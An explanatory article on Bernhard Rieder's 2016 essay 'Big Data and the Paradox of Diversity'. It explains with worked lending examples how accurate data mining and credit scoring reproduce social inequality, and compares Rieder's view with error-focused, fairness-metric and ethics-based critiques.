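# Bernhard Rieder's "Big Data and the Paradox of Diversity" (2016)

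## The essay and the kind of data analysis it discusses

*Big Data and the Paradox of Diversity* (2016) is an essay by Bernhard Rieder, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, about what large-scale data analysis does in unequal societies. His abstract describes his subject as "data mining that works", whereas critics of such analysis often point to its mistakes, such as skewed data or people whom a computer wrongly flags.

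The essay appeared in the journal *Digital Culture & Society* on 24 December 2016. Mark Coté, Paolo Gerbaudo and Jennifer Pybus edited the issue, "Politics of Big Data", and placed Rieder's sixteen-page essay in its opening part, "Critiquing Big Data", beside an article by Carolin Gerlitz on social media data. Rieder is an associate professor of new media and digital culture and works with the Digital Methods Initiative, an Amsterdam group that studies the internet with software tools. He writes in *Engines of Order* (2020), his later book on the techniques behind search engines and recommendation systems, that he has little formal technical training. But he began programming at school, worked as a web developer while at university and then taught programming for about a decade. This experience is relevant because the essay's argument depends on how the software works.

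In the abstract, Rieder describes data mining as a set of "interested readings of reality". He then discusses how machine learning reveals a society's inequalities and operates on them, guided by "economic morality" (judging people by their economic usefulness and merit). He is writing about "decentred" and "non-traditional" societies, terms he credits elsewhere to the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who used them for societies where people choose ways of life that they would once have inherited. People in such societies differ in many ways, and Rieder claims that data mining makes those differences knowable, and so "ready for profitable distinction and decision-making". The paradox of the title is probably that the variety that loosened old social categories also gives computers more ways to tell people apart.

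The abstract doesn't explain how this kind of data analysis works. Rieder does so in *Against Ethics in Data Mining*, a 2018 lecture in Vienna, and at more length in *Engines of Order*, whose first chapter reuses passages from the essay.

### Rules that people write and rules that a computer derives

Data mining means searching large datasets by computer for patterns that can support a decision or prediction. The data may record what people bought or clicked, and Rieder also mentions cultural tastes and sensor readings. The decisions he lists include pricing, hiring, policing and access to credit. A common tool for such decisions is the classifier, a procedure that assigns cases to categories. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a loan applicant "will repay" or "will default".

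Rieder gives examples of the two ways to build the model behind such a decision. In the first, people write the rule, as with the journal impact factor, a score for academic journals. It is usually the number of citations in a given year to articles the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles. Anyone who dislikes the result can argue with the formula, for example by asking why it covers two years or why a dismissive citation should count as much as an admiring one.

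In the second approach, a computer derives the rule from past cases whose outcomes are already known. Rieder's example is the spam filter, which he analyzes in *Engines of Order*. A user marks some messages as spam, and these marks are the labels. The outcome the program has to predict, spam or not spam, is the target variable. The program turns each message into a list of traits, mostly the words in it, and counts how often each trait occurs in spam and in other messages. If "Viagra" appears often in spam and rarely elsewhere, it becomes a strong clue. Most words are weak clues, but the program combines many of them into a score for each new message. When the user marks another message, the counts change, and so does the model. Nobody compiled a list of suspicious words, and it can be hard to explain simply why a message got its score.

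Rieder argues that people still make a normative choice about what matters when they use a learned model, but they make it through the data, the target variable and the labelling instead of the formula. For example, the hour at which someone applied for a loan can affect their score only if the lender recorded it. The lender also decides whether a borrower counts as a defaulter after one missed payment or after three months without payment. The target is the largest choice. A lender that predicts default will look for people who pay on time, while one that predicts profit may come to prefer people who pay late and owe fees.

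Rieder uses Facebook to show how much the choice of target matters. The company can choose time on site, or the likelihood of a click on an advert, as its target and let a classifier work out for each user which traits of a post go with it. Rieder writes that even scholars still tend to imagine a group of developers picking and weighing the News Feed's criteria by hand, a picture he considers increasingly outdated. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg described panels of users who ranked posts by how "meaningful" they found them. Rieder imagines Facebook using those rankings as labels for the same kind of classifier, which would change the feed without changing the technique.

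Labels of this sort are easy to collect, which helps explain why learned models spread. A "like" is an obvious label, but a click or a pause over a picture can also serve as one, and the people who supply these labels often do not know that they are training a model.

The contrast between the two kinds of model is not entirely clean. Rieder points out that whoever builds a spam filter must decide which words to discard and how to weight the rest, and these decisions are also written rules. The impact factor, a written formula, depends on which journals' citations somebody chose to count. The two kinds still differ in where a critic would look first. A critic can start from the weights in a written formula, but a learned model's weights result from the learning, so the desired outcome becomes what Rieder calls the "central locus of normativity".

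### One trait, two targets

In an invented example, a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 100 of whom defaulted. The records include the hour of application. Of the 220 people who applied at night, 40 defaulted. All 1,000 also saw an advert, and 50 clicked it, including 30 who had applied at night.

| Invented figures | People | Defaulted | Clicked the advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
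| Applied at night | 220 | 40 (18.2%) | 30 (13.6%) |
| Applied by day | 780 | 60 (7.7%) | 20 (2.6%) |

Once the lender knows that a person applied at night, its estimate of their default risk rises from 10% to 18.2%. The same fact raises the estimated chance that they will click on an advert from 5% to 13.6%. So a night application is a reason both to refuse someone a loan and to show them an advert.

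Simple division is enough for one trait, but a program needs a way to combine thousands of them. The simplest is the Bayes classifier, a technique from the early 1960s that Rieder uses to explain machine learning in general. It works with odds. Of the 100 defaulters, 40% applied at night, compared with 20% (180) of the 900 who repaid. Applying at night is twice as common among defaulters, so it doubles the odds of default from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 2 in 11, or 18.2%. Among the 50 people who clicked, 60% applied at night, compared with 20% of the other 950, so the same trait triples the odds of a click from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of 13.6%.

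Each further trait multiplies the odds. Suppose that prepaid phones were one and a half times as common among defaulters as among repayers. A night applicant with a prepaid phone would then have default odds of 3:9, a risk of 25%. This shortcut assumes that, among both defaulters and repayers, people with prepaid phones are no more likely than others to apply at night. Real traits tend to go together, which is why specialists call the method "naive". Rieder reports that it still classifies surprisingly well, and that more complex methods, such as neural networks, can account for such connections.

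The example shows what Rieder means by an interested reading of reality. His article on the Bayes classifier, *Scrutinizing an Algorithmic Technique* (Rieder, 2017), describes it as a reading that gives each variable meaning in relation to an operational goal. The hour of an application means nothing in particular by itself, but it becomes a warning when someone wants to avoid defaults and an opportunity when someone wants clicks.

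Rieder calls a process "interested" when people have designed it from the start around an explicit goal, whether or not it is also biased by hidden prejudice. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who likened machine learning to farming because nature does most of the work. Rieder draws a different lesson from it, that farmers want to grow crops and need not understand the world to do so. A payday lender that uses Facebook data to screen applicants needs the profiles of earlier borrowers, which are already labelled by whether each borrower repaid. It does not need a sociologist to sort every item in a profile by social class. Rieder cites the 2016 essay at the end of this passage, for the growing capacity to "read and assess the world in relation to a purpose". Likewise, the lender in the invented case never has to find out whether its night applicants work shifts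 or had an emergency.

Rieder overstates his point a little when he writes that "we know based on the decision we want to make". Forty of the 220 night applicants defaulted, and an advertiser who looked up the figure would find the same number as the lender. The goal determines which traits and outcomes people compare. The estimated default rate of 18.2% doesn't dictate a decision either, since 180 of the 220 repaid. The lender could reject everyone who applies at night, charge them more or offer them a longer repayment schedule, and a debt charity could use the same rate to decide whom to call first. Rieder allows for this when he writes that the classifier specifies neither the purpose nor what anyone does with the output.

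### Money as the test

Whether a risk of 18.2% is too high depends on how much the lender earns from repaid loans and loses on defaults. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lender earns €100 on every repaid loan and loses €600 on every default. The 220 night applicants then bring in €18,000 and cost €24,000, so the lender does better without them. If a default costs only €400, the same applicants yield a profit of €2,000 and are acceptable customers as a group, although nothing about them has changed.

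Rieder takes the term "accounting realism" from the French statistician Alain Desrosières to describe this way of treating numbers. In *How Real Are Statistics?*, Desrosières (2001) asked what people who make and use statistics mean when they call a number real. Some hold what he calls metrological realism, the view that a statistic is like the height of a mountain, which exists independently of the instruments and which a good measurement comes close to. Bookkeepers, by contrast, use money as their common unit, and many of their entries are estimates about the future. An accountant who enters a doubtful loan, for example, has to judge how likely the borrower is to repay it. No measurement could confirm that entry when it is made. It counts as real because it fits into accounts that balance and that people trust enough to act on.

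Desrosières also describes a dispute that shows how far apart the two attitudes can be. When France set up its national accounts in the 1950s and 1960s, statisticians trained in sampling objected to the accountants' rough methods for estimating items such as changes in inventories. The accountants answered that policymakers needed the figures and that a poor estimate was better than none, but the statisticians did not accept this as a defence.

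Desrosières was writing about bookkeeping and official statistics. Rieder applies his idea to data mining, both in the Vienna lecture and in *Engines of Order*. The idea fits the lender in the example, which treats a score as real enough if lending by it makes money, whether or not "creditworthiness" exists in the way that a person's height does.

The fit is not perfect, though. Desrosières contrasts the accountant's subjective judgement about a doubtful loan with the probabilities that statisticians obtain by counting repeated cases. The 18.2% in the example comes from counting, so a learned credit score combines a statistician's method with an accountant's purpose, a mixture that Desrosières had already found in business statistics. He also describes people for whom reality is the database they have access to, and who would rather not know how the data got there. The payday lender seems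 to resemble them at least as much as the bookkeeper.

Accounting realism is also narrower than Rieder's idea of interested reading, which requires only a purpose. Someone who trains a spam filter on their own inbox reads every message with a goal in mind, but that goal need not involve money. Accounting realism requires a purpose with a monetary value, as when a lender screens applicants or a platform picks advert clicks as its target.

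## The argument about accurate prediction in an unequal society

Rieder argues that people's habits now vary a great deal, but not at random. If they did vary at random, a classifier trained on them would predict nothing. A lender, for example, can learn something from the hour at which people apply for loans only if that hour is related to who repays.

The abstract gives this argument in a few lines. Rieder's Vienna lecture contains more of it, and the fullest version is in the section "Social Diversification" of *Engines of Order*. The issue's editors, Coté, Gerbaudo and Pybus (2016), also quote some phrases from the essay in *Politics of Big Data*. The argument, as reconstructed from these texts, is that people's lives have become more varied and old categories such as class describe them less well, but tastes, income, schooling and group membership still tend to go together. Software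 records much of what people do, and these patterns show up in the records. Organizations that have to choose among strangers can profit from using them. Even when their predictions are accurate, these organizations then treat people according to inequalities that many of those people inherited.

### Varied lives that still follow patterns

Rieder draws on sociologists for the claim about variety. Ulrich Beck described a "diversification" of lifestyles since the Second World War, and Giddens wrote that "choice has become obligatory". Rieder adds that consumer capitalism offers an ever finer range of goods and that many taboos have weakened in liberal democracies. It is enough for his argument that people choose differently and that software logs their choices. He leaves open whether the variety means anything, for example whether the breakfast cereals in a supermarket really differ.

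The claim about pattern comes mainly from Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who connected cultural taste with education and wealth. Rieder also argues that exploitation persists, but in forms so varied that it has become hard to speak of a "working class". Formal legal privilege has given way to advantages that often grew out of it. For instance, a woman whose grandparents could not legally buy a house now has the same rights as her neighbours but may have inherited much less.

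Enthusiasts for big data draw a different conclusion from the same variety. Coté and colleagues quote Alex Pentland, a data scientist at MIT, who dismissed markets and classes as averages over millions of small transactions between individuals. Rieder agrees that analysts can now start from individuals, but he expects them to find inequality when they do.

He also thinks that social variety creates much of the demand for data analysis. In the Vienna lecture he cites the economist Michael Spence, who pointed out in 1973 that employers cannot observe how productive applicants will be and have to judge them by their visible characteristics. These characteristics become harder to interpret when people's lives no longer follow a few familiar paths. But the same variety gives a classifier more information to use, which is probably the paradox of the title.

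Rieder admits that his account of social change is schematic and "superficial", and it contains a tension. If taste followed class as closely as Bourdieu's work suggests, class would still describe people well and a lender could ask about it. Rieder's argument requires behaviour to have enough pattern for a computer to learn from but too much variety for a few categories to capture. An analyst could test this by checking whether recorded behaviour still improves predictions about people once the usual facts about them are known.

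### What Facebook Likes revealed

Rieder's main evidence that records expose social patterns is a well-known study of Facebook users, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a personality-test app. The volunteers were 25.6 years old on average, and 62% of those who gave their gender were women. The researchers wanted to know which personal traits they could predict from the volunteers' Likes, a median of 68 per person.

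The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a user had liked something. They used a standard mathematical technique to compress the columns into 100 components, or 30 for traits with less data, each summarizing Likes that tended to occur together. They then used regression to work out how much weight to give each component when predicting a trait, and tested the result on users they had left out of the training.

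For the correct answers, the researchers took gender from users' Facebook profiles, inferred sexual orientation from whether users said there that they were interested in men or women, and judged ethnicity from profile pictures. Rieder accepts that such categories are open to dispute, but says that critics who make this point risk missing why companies find the technique attractive.

| Groups the model had to tell apart | Pairs ranked correctly |
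|---|---|
| African Americans and white Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| Users whose parents did or did not separate before they were 21 | 60% |

If someone picks one man and one woman at random from the sample, the model gives the man the higher score for being male 93% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Rieder reports the 93% for gender and the 88% for sexual orientation as "accuracy", which suggests the share of people whom the model classified correctly. Kosinski and colleagues encourage this misreading by writing of people "correctly classified" in a given percentage of cases. Rieder also leaves out that the 88% applies only to men.

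The difference matters most for small groups. The researchers labelled 4.3% of the men as gay, so a program that called every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time without using any data about them. Suppose the model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for gay men and one for straight men. If the model ranks 88% of pairs correctly, a cut-off that includes 80% of the gay men will also include about 20% of the straight men. In a group of 1,000 men, 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men would score above the cut-off, so only about 15% of the men above it would be gay.

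That is far too weak to support a conclusion about any one man, and Kosinski and colleagues warned that such inferences could endanger people even when they were wrong. But an advertiser who wanted to reach gay men would do about three and a half times better than by picking men at random. This supports Rieder's view that commercial prediction can be useful without being very accurate. He writes, with what he admits is slight exaggeration, that an accuracy of 0.51 would be enough in many commercial settings. His comparison with a coin toss also works only when two outcomes are equally common. If 10% of borrowers default, a lender can be right 90% of the time by predicting that everyone will repay, but that prediction is useless because it doesn't separate better risks from worse ones.

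The study also shows why people would struggle to hide their traits. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied on popular Likes such as "Britney Spears", each a weak clue. "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. A single random Like allowed some prediction, and each additional Like improved it by less.

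The results for traits measured on a scale were more modest. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, and 0.39 for intelligence, but only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. When the same people took the personality questionnaire twice, their two sets of scores correlated at only 0.50. A later meta-analysis of personality prediction by Azucar and colleagues, summarized in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found similar correlations, between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main traits.

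None of this directly concerns economic position, which matters most for Rieder's argument. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) come closer in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, a study of 2,623 Americans whose incomes were representative of the country. Likes and status updates alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43 and so accounted for about 18% of the variation. Facebook data still explained another 6 to 16% of the variation after a range of socio-demographic facts had been taken into account. This is good evidence for Rieder's middle position, because online behaviour contained information about income that the usual categories missed. However, the correlation never rose above 0.49, so about three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

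Researchers have also tried to predict economic position much less often than gender or age. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 studies that inferred demographic attributes from online traces. Of these, 241 predicted gender and 157 age, but only 22 predicted occupation, 16 education, 13 income and one social class.

### Credit scores and economic morality

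Rieder uses the credit score as his model for what organizations do with such patterns. In the Vienna lecture, he describes a lender whose "risk technology" draws on "thousands of pieces of data". He expects the same mechanism to spread to other areas of life until "every gesture counts".

Accurate scoring can penalize people for being poor. Two borrowers might be equally careful with money, but only one has savings. Both face the same chance of a broken boiler or a week without work, but only the one without savings would then miss payments. If the lender correctly estimates their risks of default at 2% and 10%, it would have to charge the borrower with savings about €20 and the other about €111 to break even on a one-year loan of €1,000. This assumes that defaulters repay nothing and the lender has no other costs. If the savings were a gift from the borrower's parents, that borrower would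 be charged about €91 less because of the gift. In Rieder's words, economic morality "makes economic vulnerability a liability".

This step needs less evidence than any other in the argument. It follows whenever inherited wealth affects the outcome that a lender predicts and the lender prices loans by risk. Correcting the data would not help the second borrower, because the data contain no errors.

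Rieder connects the credit score with meritocracy, the idea that rewards should follow ability and effort. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf criticized the use of academic achievement as meritocracy's central measure. Rieder argues that organizations with enough data can use a both broader and narrower understanding of merit. Any behaviour can count, including what someone buys or when they apply for a loan, which makes the understanding broader. It is presumably narrower because the behaviour counts only as a sign of economic usefulness.

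Rieder suggests that the outcome may be "bounded diversity". A lender need not disapprove of someone's choice to freelance, move house often and work at night. But if people who live like this default more often, the choice will cost them money. The paradox is therefore also that a society can accept many ways of life and still charge people for some of them.

### When more data makes lending fairer

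Rieder concedes that wider data "may reduce the influence of group discrimination", because an organization that knows more about individuals has less reason to judge them by their group. In the earlier example, 40 of the 220 people who applied for loans at night defaulted. A lender that knows only when they applied might reject them all. But if it learns that 150 of them had always paid their rent on time, and that only 6 of those 150 defaulted, it can profitably lend to that group, since their 4% risk is well below the 10% average for all borrowers.

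The extra data clearly helps those 150 people. The other 70 are worse off, because their estimated risk has risen from 18% to 49% now that it reflects the 34 defaults among them. Some may have fallen behind on their rent only because an employer cut their hours.

Rieder worries that the result could be a "permanent and personalized meritocracy". It would be permanent because each month's rent would add to the record, so the assessment would never finish, and personalized because each applicant would have a separate score. Night workers facing a rule against night applications would share a grievance, whereas 70 people with different scores might each conclude that the problem was their own. Rieder quotes Dahrendorf's remark that meritocracy seems to be "simply another version of the inequality that characterises all societies".

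This objection depends on a political judgement. A lender has to choose somehow, and many people would prefer to be judged on their own record than on their neighbours'. Rieder's worry is strongest for someone who thinks credit or work should depend less on a person's economic record. The concession is also uncertain. Rent payments may separate individuals within a group, but the Facebook study found that Likes reveal ethnicity very well, so richer data can also bring group membership back into a decision.

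### From profitable prediction to a governing morality

In the abstract, Rieder makes the larger claim that data analysis installs economic morality as "the central guiding principle". This does not follow from the profits alone. A lender can turn people down without thinking less of them, just as an insurer can charge more for a house beside a river without blaming its owner.

Competition is part of the missing explanation. Rieder writes that digital marketplaces reward companies that predict even slightly better than their rivals. Suppose two lenders share the 1,000 borrowers equally and, as before, earn €100 on a repaid loan and lose €600 on a default. Each makes €15,000. If one starts rejecting night applicants and they all go to the other, the first lender's profit rises to €18,000 and the second's falls to €12,000. The second may think the practice unfair, but it now has a strong reason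 to copy it. A rule can therefore come to determine how a whole market treats people even if nobody in the market thinks it is right.

Calling that rule a morality also implies that people come to see the results as deserved. To support this, Rieder relies on the popularity of meritocracy and the place of competition in modern thought. In the lecture he cites Michel Foucault's argument that neoliberals, unlike classical liberals, see competition rather than exchange as the source of wealth. Rieder argues that as competition spreads into areas such as the public sector, there are more occasions to rank people by data.

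These ideas could help to justify data mining, but they are older than it, and their popularity doesn't show that data mining strengthens them. Better evidence would be that people with low scores come to blame themselves, or that employers and officials start to treat a credit score as a sign of good character. Studies that measure how well Likes predict traits cannot settle whether data mining has this effect. The essay's claim sounds more cautious in Coté and colleagues' summary than in the abstract. They write that the growing capacity to know society in this way "may become" what Rieder calls a "mode of governing through measuring".

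Rieder also calls the new understanding of merit a "powerful disciplinary mechanism", which suggests that people will change their behaviour to suit it. That is plausible for rent, because tenants can see why paying on time might help them, but much less plausible for Curly Fries. People cannot adapt to a clue they don't know about, and if they all began to like Curly Fries to seem clever, the clue would stop working. The discipline is therefore likely to be strongest where people know or can guess what counts, unless the uncertainty makes them careful about everything they do online. Kosinski and colleagues raised the related possibility that people who learned how much their data revealed might stop using digital technology altogether.

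## Where Rieder parts from bias, ethics and fairness approaches

Most critics of data mining start from a fault, such as skewed records, scores nobody can explain, or past cases labelled by prejudiced people. Rieder lists these complaints in the Vienna lecture and thinks the ethics debate has made the technology easier to relate to. But none of the complaints applies to a lender who correctly charges a borrower without savings more than one who has them. Rieder's interest in such cases puts him at odds with people who share many of his worries. Some doubt that the predictions work, some want to write fairness into the software, and others want the people who use it to behave better.

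### Bad predictions that still pay

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to decide how to treat that person. A college does this when it admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not when it trains a program to imitate its admissions officers, because that program predicts no future event. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that many predictive optimization systems fail by their developers' own standards.

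The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including a bail tool, a hiring platform and the online lender Upstart. They checked each case for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. They conclude that people should regard any such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws.

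Some of the failures they describe are large. In 2017 Epic, an American health software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic said the tool ranked 76% to 83% of pairs correctly, the same measure used in the Facebook study. Hundreds of hospitals installed it before a 2021 study found the figure was 63%. Another tool, which courts use to decide whom to detain before trial, was built from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts locked up too many people.

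Wang and colleagues chose their eight systems for their consequences, so the results don't give a failure rate for prediction in general. Some of the evidence is also circumstantial, often because developers disclose so little. But errors can do severe harm. A Dutch program introduced in 2013 wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data, and the accusations led to debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Rieder's essay sets such errors aside, which is a real gap in cases like this one.

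Rieder could reply that a poor prediction can still make money. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples has scores as weak as the sepsis tool's, and that the scores of defaulters and repayers again form two bell curves of equal width. Without scores, the lender accepts all 1,000 applicants and earns €30,000. With them, it earns the most, about €33,400, by rejecting 148 people, of whom 26 would have defaulted and 122 would have repaid. The scores raise profit even though 82% of the rejections are mistakes, so "data mining that works" has to mean data mining that works for the organization using it.

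Narayanan (2025), a Princeton computer scientist who worked on the study of the eight systems, takes this further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He argues that some hiring tools may save employers money without predicting anything. Journalists who tested Retorio, a program that assesses applicants on video, found that digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a video made it score much higher. Narayanan suspects that employers don't much care, because ordinary interviews are also bad at finding good workers. A company therefore loses little by switching to software, and it cuts costs and gains a legal defence.

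This is a problem for Rieder, because a tool's commercial success doesn't prove that it has detected any real pattern in society. If the scores are close to random, the inequality lies in who has to take the test. According to Narayanan, these tools are most common in low-paid work such as retail and call centres, and employers rarely use them to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them.

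The two sides also overlap more than their titles suggest. One flaw that Wang and colleagues describe can occur even when the prediction is correct. A court that sets a high bail because it expects someone to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because of poor marks and the other to start a company, but tutoring would help only the first. Narayanan points to Liu, Raji and colleagues' *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) for methods that estimate what an action would change as well as what will happen without it.

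Another flaw almost illustrates Rieder's idea of an interested reading. The program ImpactPro selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Some patients cost less because they had trouble getting treatment, so low costs did not mean good health. Wang and colleagues count this as a mismatch between the target and what people really care about, though there may be no mismatch for an organization that cares about costs.

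Critics who focus on error have the better argument where one wrong decision can ruin someone, as with detention or an accusation of fraud. Rieder's premise holds up well in lending and advertising, where a company makes thousands of small bets and needs only a slight advantage.

### What fairness rules can repair

Lawyers can already object to an accurate prediction. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a rule can count as discriminatory because it disproportionately harms a legally protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst applied the doctrine to data mining in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). Rieder quotes their remark that data mining takes the existing world "as a given" and ranks candidates by their predicted attributes in that world. However, an American employer can often defend a test by showing that it predicts job performance,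 as a good classifier does.

Computer scientists have tried to turn fairness into rules that anyone can check. This is appealing because it turns a vague complaint about bias into a number that a company has to explain. But Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that two reasonable rules cannot both be met when an outcome is more common in one group than in another. One rule is that, in both groups, an equal share of the people flagged as risky should go on to default. The other is that the model should make mistakes equally often in both groups.

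In the following example, 60% of the flagged people default in either group, and the model misses 40% of the defaulters in either group.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulters | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Repayers flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Share of repayers wrongly flagged | 4.4% | 17.1% |

Someone in group B who would have repaid is almost four times as likely to get a false warning. No adjustment can avoid this while the other figures stay the same, because they fix the result:

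false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that defaults, PPV is the share of flagged people who default, and FNR is the share of defaulters whom the model misses. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first factor is 1/9 in group A and 3/7 in group B, which gives 4.4% and 17.1%.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a high-risk rating. The developer answered that a high rating meant the same for both groups. ProPublica and the developer were both right about the figures. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants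 reoffended, so a rating that meant the same for both groups had to produce unequal rates of at least one kind of error. A critic of the data could still object that COMPAS predicts re-arrest, which depends partly on where the police look for crime.

The conflict disappears if a model makes no mistakes. It would reject 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and nobody in either group would receive a false warning. Rieder would still object to this model, even though it would satisfy anyone who judges fairness by comparing error rates.

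Another kind of rule applies even to perfect predictions. Statistical parity requires that equal shares of each group receive a given decision. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) thought this insufficient alone, because a company could satisfy it by deliberately choosing the wrong members of a minority. Their rule compares individuals instead. Someone, perhaps a regulator, publishes a measure, from 0 to 1, of how different any two people are for the task at hand. Their chances of any outcome may not differ by more than that amount. If two people are 0.1 apart, their chances of seeing an advert for a good loan may differ by at most ten percentage points.

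The researchers then showed that this rule can produce very different outcomes for different groups, even when a lender treats similar people alike. In a population of 1,000, their proportions give a minority of 100 people, 90 of whom have low credit scores, and a majority of 900, 90 of whom also have low scores. If the lender shows its better loan to everyone with a high score, 90% of the majority will see it but only 10% of the minority.

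For such cases Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which requires parity between the groups while treating similar people within each group alike. If the lender keeps its policy for the majority, it has to show the better loan to 90 members of the minority. The ten with high scores all see it, and a lottery gives each of the others an 89% chance, while majority members with the same low score have no chance. Whether that is fair depends on what the score means. Dwork and colleagues mention the view that a measure may miss potential that people could not develop because they lacked equal access to resources.

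In the lecture, Rieder asks practical questions about who would define the protected groups, what risks collecting data on membership would carry, how such classifications would affect society and whether the remedies would suit other countries. A lender that wants to equalize outcomes between ethnic groups must know or guess each applicant's ethnicity, and someone could later steal the data or use them for another purpose. French law, for example, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity.

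The remedy, a formula for parity, may not even suit the United States. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that American courts had rejected racial quotas and point systems in university admissions but allowed race as one factor in a broader judgement of an applicant. A parity formula looks more like a quota than like that kind of judgement. In 2023 the Supreme Court effectively ended race-conscious admissions.

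Rieder's questions apply to much of anti-discrimination law too, so they aren't enough reason to reject fairness rules. Refusing to record group membership also makes discrimination harder to detect. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity, for example, will struggle to tell whether it treats one group worse.

A more serious limit is that poverty is not usually a protected characteristic. If the borrower with savings and the one without were of the same sex and ethnicity, parity between groups would not change the difference in what they pay. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit when they call their approach "local" and accept that fair decisions in separate places do not necessarily produce a just society.

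The history of credit scoring gives some support to both sides. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, describe it as partly an unintended result of rules against discrimination. In the early 1970s the American government barred lenders from considering race, sex or marital status, so they turned to detailed records of what individuals spent and saved. A fairness rule thus helped to create the mechanism that Rieder criticizes. Scores let lenders charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them, and borrowing grew rapidly. More detailed data therefore widened access to credit, but on unequal terms. According to Fourcade and Healy, the poorest often remained outside the system and dealt mainly in cash.

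Upstart, a newer lender, says its model is significantly more accurate than traditional ones and will continue to be fair. Greater accuracy would not by itself show that more people get loans, since the rent records in the earlier example helped 150 applicants and hurt 70. It also matters what the model predicts, which Wang and colleagues list as repayment or future salary. A model that predicts salary could give lower scores to underpaid people, even if they would repay every instalment.

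### Professional conduct or politics

Rieder's Vienna lecture, *Against Ethics in Data Mining*, is less hostile to ethics than its title suggests. He calls the ethics debate an excellent starting point and presents *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2016), a map of the debate by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues. He objects that much of this work concentrates on the behaviour of individual researchers and companies, and often ends in guides such as *Ten Simple Rules for Responsible Big Data Research*. The philosopher John Caputo wrote that ethics "makes safe". Rieder borrows the phrase and wants to make the subject "unsafe" by bringing out conflicts over what a good life or a good society would be.

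Rieder acknowledges that the ethicists care about more than mistakes. He quotes Mittelstadt and colleagues' observation that an action can be discriminatory "solely from its effect on a protected class", even when the evidence behind it is sound. He agrees with them on this but disagrees about who should decide what to do about it.

Rieder uses Facebook as his example of a company trying to act ethically. When Zuckerberg announced in 2018 that he would change the News Feed's goal to "meaningful social interactions", he said he expected people to spend less time on the site, which seemed to conflict with a business that sells advertising. Rieder compares the announcement with Milton Friedman's 1970 complaint that the doctrine of social responsibility replaces markets with political mechanisms. Friedman was arguing against the doctrine, but Rieder takes his point to show that what looks like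 a question of good behaviour is also a dispute about capitalism. A code of conduct can't settle whether shareholders should give up money for better conversations, or who decides which conversations are better.

There is still a good case for working on conduct, because people inside companies choose the targets and labels and can change them faster than a parliament can pass a law. Narayanan gives two examples of organizations responding to criticism. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program after finding it was biased against women, and British police changed a tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. But he adds that neither would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. Companies also learned to advertise that their hiring software had passed a bias audit, while nobody outside checked whether it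 could identify good workers.

Narayanan doesn't cite Rieder, but he arrives at a similar position. He discusses a 2016 investigation into Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that the share of white residents whose neighbourhoods qualified was over double the share of black residents. Amazon said that it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. If so, the system probably worked as intended and followed a pattern left by segregation. Narayanan thinks that scholars cannot calculate how much of that history a delivery company should correct, and he would leave the question to democratic politics.

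He is also more open than Rieder about what politics might decide. Redistribution is unpopular in the United States, and he suspects that some advocates prefer technical definitions of fairness because these seem to avoid the argument over it. Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness measures might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Rieder moves the question into politics, which means accepting that voters may side with the lender.

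Rieder's own proposals are brief. He wants political limits on what organizations may do, and notes that the European Union's data protection law "is not a recommendation". He also suggests compensating people for the effects of technology on social inequality. He suggests public alternatives to some private infrastructure, although he thinks antitrust action may be more realistic.

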